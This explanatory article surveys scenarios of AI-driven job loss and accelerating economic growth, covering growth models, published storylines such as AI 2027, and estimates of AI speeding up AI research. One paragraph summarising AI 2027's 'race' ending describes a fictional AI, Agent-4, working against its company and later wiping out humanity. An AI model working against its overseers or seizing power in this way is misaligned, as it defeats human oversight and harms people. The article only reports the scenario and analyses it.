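# Scenarios of AI-driven job displacement and accelerating economic growth

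## The chain of events and the economics needed to follow it

Scenarios of AI-driven job displacement and accelerating growth describe how progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could cost many people their jobs while economic output grows far faster than it does now. A scenario here is a sequence of events based on stated assumptions, and is not necessarily a forecast. The scenarios differ considerably in speed and outcome, but most share four links.

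AI speeds up AI research. The resulting systems match people at office work, meaning management, professional, sales and clerical jobs, and firms replace workers with them. Growth then compounds because the extra output pays for more computers and research, which raise output again. The research step also has its own loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further.

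### Which links can hold without the others

Not every event in this chain causes the next, and a reader can accept some links and reject others.

AI research could speed up with little effect on the rest of the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the "narrow" abilities that help to find better algorithms from the "broad" abilities that matter for economic output. Running and timing a program shows whether it trains a model faster, but it may take years to find out whether a hiring decision or a piece of strategic advice was good. AI could therefore improve quickly at work that is easy to check, which includes much of mathematics and programming, and slowly at the rest, though Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues also think that progress may eventually spread.

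AI's ability to do a job does not by itself put anyone out of work either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may keep their jobs even if AI can do the work equally well at equal cost, because the technology spreads slowly or regulation protects them. The same applies to accountants.

Mass displacement does not need runaway AI research. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's office work by then, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five office workers is unemployed. Cheap AI labour in ordinary production accounts for nearly all of this, while faster research raises output per worker by well under 1 percent. The paper attaches no probability to the scenario. Its model also leaves out some of the feedback between research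 and automation, so it could not have produced a research-driven explosion with any inputs. The scenario is therefore no evidence that such an explosion won't happen.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that fully automating production, so that machines build more machines, would also raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. The effects of automating research alone are less certain. Fast growth and the replacement of workers are the hardest pair to separate, because in nearly all the models reviewed, growth driven by machines that substitute for people also shrinks workers' share of national income. The exception depends on a rather special assumption about how firms make consumer goods.

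### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its percentage change, adjusted for inflation. If output rises from 100 to 102, growth is 2 percent.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery with the same bakers and the same ovens bakes 3 percent more bread, its TFP has risen by 3 percent. If it bakes more because it bought another oven, some or all of the gain comes from the added capital. The distinction matters for AI because a country can raise its GDP by building many data centres without getting much better at using its labour and capital.

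The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the rest is the capital share. If a country earns 100 dollars and 60 go to workers, the labour share is 60 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers' pay can rise even as their share falls. If output triples while the labour share halves from 60 to 30 percent, workers' total income rises from 60 to 90 dollars. This is why Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall even as the labour share collapses.

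An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. If increasing the number of researchers by 1 percent increases discoveries by 0.5 percent, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

The elasticity of substitution describes how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, and much of the disagreement over AI and growth depends on its value. Suppose a firm's costs are split evenly between drafting reports and checking them, and AI suddenly supplies ten times as much drafting while the amount of checking stays the same. In the standard formula, output rises 5.5-fold if the two tasks are perfect substitutes and about 3.2-fold if the elasticity is 1. At an elasticity of 0.5 it rises only 1.8-fold, and even unlimited drafting could never more than double it, because unchecked reports pile up. When the elasticity is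 below 1, the scarce input limits total output, and economists call it a bottleneck. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which comes originally from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other estimates fall both above and below 1.

### Why economists break jobs into tasks

Like the drafting example, most economic models of AI treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A task is one type of work within a job, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, each instance of a task goes to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. Suppose a contract review takes a lawyer two hours at 100 dollars an hour, and an AI system does it equally well for 20 dollars. The firm gives the review to the AI system and keeps the lawyer for the negotiation. This is called automation, because AI does the task alone. If the lawyer still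 does the review but finishes it in half an hour with AI's help, it is called augmentation.

Modelling whole jobs would miss most of this, since AI rarely becomes able to do everything in an occupation at once. It would also miss how automating some tasks affects the job that remains. Korinek and colleagues cite work by Autor and Thompson in which automating an occupation's less expert tasks raises the pay of the people still in it, and automating the expert tasks lowers it. The model Korinek and colleagues use is cruder, with only two groups of occupations, office work and everything else, and a single wage within each group.

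### Steady growth and growth that speeds up

Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, which means that output doubles at regular intervals. (For low rates, dividing 70 by the growth rate gives the approximate number of years per doubling.) At 2 percent a year, output doubles in about 35 years. At 15 percent, it doubles in about five years, and after 35 years it is more than 130 times as large.

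Both of these are steady growth. In the more radical scenarios, the growth rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 35 years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so the second takes 17.5 years and the third takes 8.75. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 70 years, so on paper output becomes infinite 70 years after the start. Mathematicians call that point a singularity.

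Growth can speed up forever without reaching a singularity. If the first doubling takes 35 years and the next ones take a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, each is shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit, so output stays finite at every date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that the usual equations leave out this possibility because the formula they use makes any faster-than-exponential growth end in a singularity. In an earlier version of their review, Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out infinite output, and that the important question is whether growth could follow a path toward a singularity for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short.

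"Explosive" growth has two meanings in this literature. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines it as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, which doubles output in under three years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as growth whose rate keeps rising. An economy growing at a constant 35 percent a year meets only the first definition. If growth instead creeps up from 2.0 to 2.1 to 2.2 percent, it may meet the second definition and still look ordinary for a long time. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson and his co-authors on the 2026 results, notes that output may take many decades to reach runaway growth when the feedback is only just strong enough. The second definition is more useful for following the models, but working out how fast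 growth would be also requires numbers.

Growth rates have risen before. Davidson's 2021 report points out that the growth of world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, even though output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for the last 150. A forecaster who extrapolates only the last 150 years will therefore predict 2 percent growth indefinitely, instead of the acceleration they would predict from the longer record.

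### Why research gets harder

Whether growth can keep speeding up depends largely on research. Economists treat research as a kind of production in which researchers produce ideas and those ideas raise productivity. Several influential models from around 1990 assumed that the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate.

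*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) showed that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts the idea that more research effort brings faster growth. Research effort had increased enormously, but the growth rate had not risen. The paper's revised model has diminishing returns to research, so each further proportional gain in technology takes more effort than the last. A fixed number of researchers then produces ever slower growth. Steady growth needs a research workforce that keeps expanding, which in the long run depends on population growth.

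Bloom, Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020), measured how steep the decline is. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one yields, which they call research productivity. For the US economy as a whole, they use TFP growth as the output of research. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing investment in research, software and other intellectual products by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number that the money could have hired. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, this effective number rose 23-fold, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, as The Register reported in *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).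 A country that starts with 1,000 researchers would need 8,000 about 39 years later to grow at the same percentage rate.

National research productivity could fall even if each line of research stayed as productive as ever, because the extra researchers might be spread over more products. To address this objection, Bloom and colleagues looked at single technologies. The density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop seeds fell by about 5 percent a year. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they examined, though they consider the firm data less reliable. The case studies answer the objection fairly well. Bloom and colleagues count whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage as one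 idea, so the results do not mean that humanity is running out of ideas in the everyday sense. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

### Good's argument and its gap

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the feedback idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* also quotes Good's judgement that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

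Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements need not add up to much. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, that one designs a successor 5 percent better, and each later gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 percent better than the first. An explosion requires gains that hold up from one generation to the next, and Good gave no reason to expect them. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or something else in the loop runs short.

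Later writers named the process recursive self-improvement, but the term is ambiguous. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing.

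Diminishing returns do not refute Good either. In Jones's model, the supply of researchers depends on population, which grows slowly. AI researchers would run on chips, and the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite in their column. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers. Computing power is growing much faster than the research burden, which doubles every 13 years, but this comparison overstates the advantage of AI researchers. Bloom and colleagues suspect that research productivity in semiconductors fell so fast because the industry expanded its research so fast, and a rapid increase in AI researchers could use up the easier ideas in the same way. The argument therefore depends on whether AI technology that is 1 percent better makes further improvement more than 1 percent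 faster, which would mean an elasticity above 1. Cunningham and colleagues report values well below 1 in traditional industries, from farming to chip-making, but the products of those industries did not do the research.

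## What the published storylines say happens, and in what order

The best-known storylines about AI and the economy start inside an AI company, where AI takes over the company's own research before it takes many other jobs. Critics have offered two other sequences. In one, AI automates ordinary jobs first and research late. In the other, it spreads over decades, as electricity did. (Other scenarios, such as Citrini Research's for 2028 and the three from the Anthropic Institute, concentrate on jobs and incomes.)

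### *Situational Awareness*: research first

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays dated June 2024, gives an early and detailed version of the research-first story. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started from two trends. The computing power used to train leading models grew about threefold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of computing power about three times as effective each year. Together these trends give about a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, his best guess for the four years after GPT-4 is higher, at 100,000-fold, with a range from 1,000-fold to a million-fold.

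A gain of about that size separated OpenAI's GPT-2 from GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner compares to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. He argues that another such gain would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, meaning a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. This is the least rigorous part of the argument, because the trends measure only what goes into a model, and he relies on the comparison with schoolchildren to infer what the model will be able to do. Aschenbrenner concedes that the error bars are large and that progress could stall if training data runs out.

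He expects the result to look like a remote employee. The chatbots of 2024 had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and lost track of what they were doing on long projects. Once developers removed those limits, a firm could take on an AI system like a new hire, give it access to the company's messages and software, and leave it to work on a project for weeks. Earlier systems take a lot of work to fit into a business, and he thinks many firms would still be doing that work when the remote employee arrived and made it unnecessary. The economic value of AI could then rise quite suddenly.

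AI research is the job that matters most in this story, because people do it entirely on computers. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading company. He assumes that about a million times more effort would make algorithms improve only ten times as fast, so that a decade of progress takes a year. This means each tenfold increase in effort makes research about 1.5 times as fast. That estimate looks cautious, but it would still be too high if the supply of chips for experiments limited the speed of research regardless of how much effort was added.

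Aschenbrenner says the best objection he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies produce most of the progress at the frontier, probably because academics lack the chips to test their ideas. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics worked on the wrong problems and didn't know what the companies knew. He also thinks automated researchers would waste fewer experiments. Colleagues agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative tests could cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of 3 to 10. Where that saving falls short of tenfold, he counts on better intuition and models that need less computing power to make up the difference.

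He also gives a slower timetable, in case the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate. AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, by at least three times in 2027–28, and by ten times or more in 2028–29. AI then becomes superintelligent, meaning vastly better than people at intellectual work. It solves robotics, then speeds up research in every other field, and robots build factories that build more robots.

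Aschenbrenner says the economy could then grow by 30 percent a year or more, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". At 30 percent, output takes almost nine years to grow tenfold, while at two doublings a year it takes 20 months. He considers such growth a fairly straightforward result of economists' models. Those models can produce it when production is fully automated, so the timing depends heavily on how soon robots arrive. He allows a few years' delay for robotics, and expects regulation to protect some jobs, such as those of doctors and lawyers, for longer.

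According to his note on a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page (2024), Aschenbrenner later founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he now has a financial interest in the subject.

### *AI 2027*: the same order, month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story in far more detail. Daniel Kokotajlo is another former OpenAI researcher. The scenario, published on April 3, 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains its models above all to help with AI research.

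The story uses a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from growing computing power, which AI doesn't speed up at this stage, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

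In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5. By late 2026 AI has begun to take jobs but has also created others. Junior software engineers are in trouble, while people who can manage teams of AI systems do very well. The multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, and in March a model called Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which match 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times human speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of research limit progress.

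The company then trains its models in research taste, the ability to judge what to study and which experiments to run. The multiplier reaches 10 in June and 50 in September, when Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research. By December 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence.

Office jobs are affected later because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. The public gets nothing close to them until July 2027, when the company releases a cheap version of Agent-3 that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies nearly stop hiring programmers, and start-ups try to disrupt almost every office profession.

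The story splits into two endings in October, when OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and an oversight committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Many people then lose their jobs in 2028 while growth becomes "stratospheric", and some of them take very well-paid work building factories under AI direction. By the end of that year, the factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 nearly everyone either lives on a generous basic income or pretends to do a job, and in 2030 the AI wipes out humanity.

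The robot economy in this ending would double in about a year on its own, and faster by trading with the human economy. The scenario has growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 32-fold, which would cut a doubling time of 20 years to under eight months. Its main reference point is that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak support because a car factory buys its steel, chips and electricity, so its output is little guide to how fast a whole industrial economy could copy itself. The scenario also cites plants and insects, which can double within weeks, and acknowledges that all of this is hard to predict.

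The steps between research milestones are better supported. For each one, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate how long people alone would take, then shorten that time according to how much AI speeds up the work. They also allow for limits on progress. If people would exhaust the possible improvements after five to ten years, AI that made the work 100 times faster would exhaust them in about 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off.

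"AI 2027" presented 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI. Its authors' median estimates were somewhat later, and they have since pushed their dates back. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run about five times faster or slower, so that year of progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Firms and governments would have far more time to react at the slower pace.

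### Broad automation first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect the reverse order, with AI taking over a large share of ordinary work before it can do the whole job of a researcher. They make this case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI.

They begin by noting that research seems to explain little of economic growth. Between 1988 and 2022, output per worker-hour in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Research funded by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and public research perhaps another 0.2, so together they account for about a fifth of the growth. Much of the rest came from more equipment per worker, better management and learning on the job.

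Ordinary labour matters more to output than research labour does. The elasticity of output with respect to ordinary labour is around 0.6, and Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity for research at roughly a fifth of that. Even when they attribute all growth in total factor productivity to research, as Bloom and colleagues do, they find an elasticity of only about 0.3. A company that wants revenue will therefore aim AI at the work on which the economy spends most, and the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

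These figures describe an economy in which research and other work grow at roughly similar rates, but AI might not expand them equally. Nobody knows whether the elasticities hold over such a large range, but if they do, raising output about fourfold would take a tenfold increase in ordinary labour or a 100,000-fold increase in research effort. Aschenbrenner expects an even larger increase in research effort, though at first only in AI research, which is a small part of all research.

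Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI research could accelerate on its own, because researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. They admit that there is no good estimate of how far ideas and experiments can replace each other, so neither side can settle the matter.

They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. Of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, they judged that AI could do six by abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six was among the five most important. The other tasks require laboratory work, coordination with colleagues or long projects. An AI system that could do all of these tasks could also do many routine jobs. The example works well for medicine, but AI researchers don't work with tissue samples, and in Aschenbrenner's scenario only AI research has to be automated early.

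Abilities have since developed in an order closer to the research-first story. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had been reluctant to believe that AI would automate AI research from end to end. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, wrote that he now thinks this is under way. AI remains much less reliable at general remote work. The Remote Labor Index tests whether it can complete online freelance projects, from architecture and animation to data analysis, without help. The success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported. That is a sixfold rise in nine months, but a remote employee who failed at five projects out of six would not keep the job. (Many of the projects involve design or video, so the figure may understate how well AI does at ordinary paperwork.)

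None of this refutes the claim about value, because most of the revenue from AI could still come from customer service and accounting even if AI learns to do research early. Erdil and Barnett also don't expect AI to stay limited. In a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one of them wrote that AI will eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything, and that this doesn't undermine the argument. They expect waves of automation to put many people out of work and change public opinion, followed by growth perhaps ten times as fast as today's, or faster.

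The public might get much less warning if research is automated first. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes how automated research could dramatically speed up AI progress while most people and policymakers hardly notice, at least at first.

### Decades of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question the speed of the whole chain. They expect transformative economic effects to come "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, a post in the newsletter Second Thoughts). Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they class AI with electricity, the car and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial.

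Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals try the product and continues as people and organisations change how they work. A model's test scores belong to the invention stage, and Narayanan stresses that they don't show whether a product is useful. He uses electrification to show how long the later stages can take. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only after they rearranged their factories around electric power.

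The performance of new models neither confirms nor refutes this view. When OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of expectations and interest in the essay surged, Narayanan and Kapoor told their new supporters, "you might have misunderstood the thesis." In a 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan readily accepted that AI's abilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly.

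The expectation of slow adoption conflicts most sharply with Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which AI works like a remote employee. A sufficiently capable AI system might do much of the work of fitting itself into a firm, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. Better AI shortens delays caused by technical integration, but it helps much less with delays caused by regulation, liability or the time people need to trust a new system.

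A slow start is also weak evidence that adoption will stay slow. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI normal. *AI 2027* also describes only modest job losses in late 2026. The better test is whether firms adopt each new generation of AI faster than the last.

### The four storylines compared

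| | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Erdil and Barnett | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated first | AI research | Programming, then the rest of AI research | Ordinary tasks in many industries | Separate tasks, as useful products appear |
| What drives growth | AI research in every field, then robot factories | Robots and factories under AI direction | AI labour across the economy, with the proceeds reinvested | New products and reorganised work |
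| When office jobs go | AI can do nearly all remote work by about 2027; some jobs last longer | Junior programmers from late 2026, most others in 2028–29 | In waves over years or decades, before growth explodes | No sudden loss; change over decades |
| What limits the pace | Chips for experiments, the last hard tasks, regulation | Chips for experiments, later raw materials and construction | Computing power and the range of tasks AI can do | How fast people and organisations adapt |
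| Assumption that would sink it if false | Automated researchers can get ten times as much from the same chips | AI that programs well soon learns to choose good research | AI can't automate its own research long before most other work | Better AI can't greatly shorten adoption |

### What a story can do that an equation cannot

The timing of job losses in *AI 2027* depends on a company's decision to keep its best models private. Growth models don't include such decisions, or a committee that splits 6–4. Writing a story forces an author to say who has the technology, who knows about it and what they do next. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions, and say that writing a complete scenario raised questions they had missed. Dated events also let readers check later who was right.

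Equations show more clearly than stories how much an assumption matters. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, an economist can change how easily machines replace office workers and see the effect on wages. A reader of *AI 2027* can't tell how growth in 2028 would change if robots cost twice as much. Incomes and spending also have to add up in a model, whereas a story can include "stratospheric" growth without an account of who buys the output. A model's precision can also mislead, because its results don't reflect events its equations leave out.

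Each added detail makes a story more vivid and less probable. If a storyline needs five events, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 33 percent chance. With ten such events, the chance is 11 percent. "AI takes most office jobs by 2030 after China steals a leading model" can't be more likely than "AI takes most office jobs by 2030", although it may feel more convincing. Judging the longer version more likely is a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

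A storyline's main claim can be more likely than its full plot, because many of the plot's details are incidental. Mass job losses, for example, could happen without the theft in the plot. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that an earlier scenario he wrote in August 2021 got many things wrong. But it also predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

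## How AI that improves AI research could speed itself up

The research-first storylines depend on AI progress continuing to accelerate once AI does much of the research. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo estimated how much faster research would become at each stage. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

Researchers find better algorithms, so the same computing power trains a more capable model. That model takes over some of the research or helps people do it faster, which adds to the total research effort and produces still better algorithms. For example, if a model finds a way to train its successor with half the chips, the company can use the other half to train an even better model, then use that one to find the next improvement. As with Good's machines, the effect depends on how much of each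 gain carries over to the next round.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues give each step a number. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent, and it already allows for ideas getting harder to find. The second number is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent. The third is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

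return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The formula is Jones's 1995 model with the help that AI gives to research added and the terms rearranged.

Suppose the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. If the product is 0.5, a 1 percent improvement in the algorithms leads to a further 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, so progress fades after a total gain of 2 percent. If the product is exactly 1, each 1 percent improvement leads to another 1 percent, and efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. If the product is 1.5, the first 1 percent leads to 1.5 percent, then 2.25 percent, and growth accelerates.

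A loop that fades can still have large effects. With a product of 0.5, every improvement from outside the loop, such as hiring more researchers, ends up twice as large. AI progress could therefore run at about double its old speed for years without becoming self-sustaining, as long as companies kept adding people and chips.

### Putting in the numbers

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of staff at the leading companies and the supply of chips for experiments, which implies a return of about 1.

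They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. They assume that better algorithms raise the score just as extra computing power for training does, which gives a value of 6.5 for the third term. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points to the score.

Almost no data exist for the second term, so they calculate the value it would need. Since the other terms are 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

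The best available figure falls short of that. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which makes the product of the three terms about 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the gain would have to be nearly twelvefold. (The match is loose, because staff gave the fourfold figure for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.)

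Even 9 percent is probably too high, because research depends on chips for experiments as well as staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share also holds for research, then under the simplest formula a fourfold gain in what staff produce raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

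The first term could shift the answer in the opposite direction. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely, and the threshold depends on which one is used. In the table, research effort triples every year and only the growth rate of efficiency varies.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
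| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training (the value used above) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development, a 2026 estimate | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, 9 percent per point would be enough, and AI progress would already be self-sustaining. That estimate probably overstates the return, because research effort has lately grown much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Still, the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on a growth rate that outsiders can only estimate.

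### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that they expect the true gain was somewhat lower.

When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the reported value of the work rose only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. An earlier METR trial had found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slower. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated a speedup of about 4 percent among newly recruited developers, with a margin of error that included zero. That estimate is probably too low, since the developers and tasks that benefit most from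 AI may have dropped out of the experiment. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, code written with AI is generally sloppier and fewer people understand how it works, though much AI research can tolerate that.

Favaro and Clark also report that in the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code. Research output need not have risen as much. METR (2026) assumed that engineers used to spend half their time coding, and that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work, research output then rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8-fold. If AI writes longer or worse code, the gain is smaller.

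It is also unclear how much faster staff would have to work to double the speed of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that they would need to be about 40 times as productive, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that about five times would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain in March should have sped up AI progress a lot.

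For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but considered that share very uncertain.

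Staff who used the newest internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. These reports are probably inflated, and they coincided with a doubling of progress, so Anthropic's 40-fold estimate looks much too high.

The finding has weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed look impressive. Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index had already nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time companies began to train models to reason step by step. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the 80 percent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)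 reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal, saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

Part of the rise in published estimates comes from better data. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at about 1.7-fold, and that the figure rose to 1.9-fold once METR included unreleased models.

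Speed could have doubled without the loop passing the threshold, because Anthropic was still adding chips and a loop with a product of about 0.5 could produce a doubling by itself. But research effort is probably becoming more responsive to capability. The 9 percent is an average over all the progress since February 2025, whereas acceleration depends on how much the next point adds. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

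Anthropic's staff polls support the same conclusion. The 12-fold figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5, that doubling would exceed 15 percent per point. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, and because the polls measure individual output, they overstate the gain in total research effort. Even so, they make it hard to treat the 9 percent figure as current.

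### If AI did all the research

The calculations so far describe research that people do with AI's help. Forethought, a research group, has estimated what would happen once AI did all of it. In the simplest case, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The second and third terms then multiply to 1, so whether progress accelerates depends on the return to research. It accelerates if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of the software.

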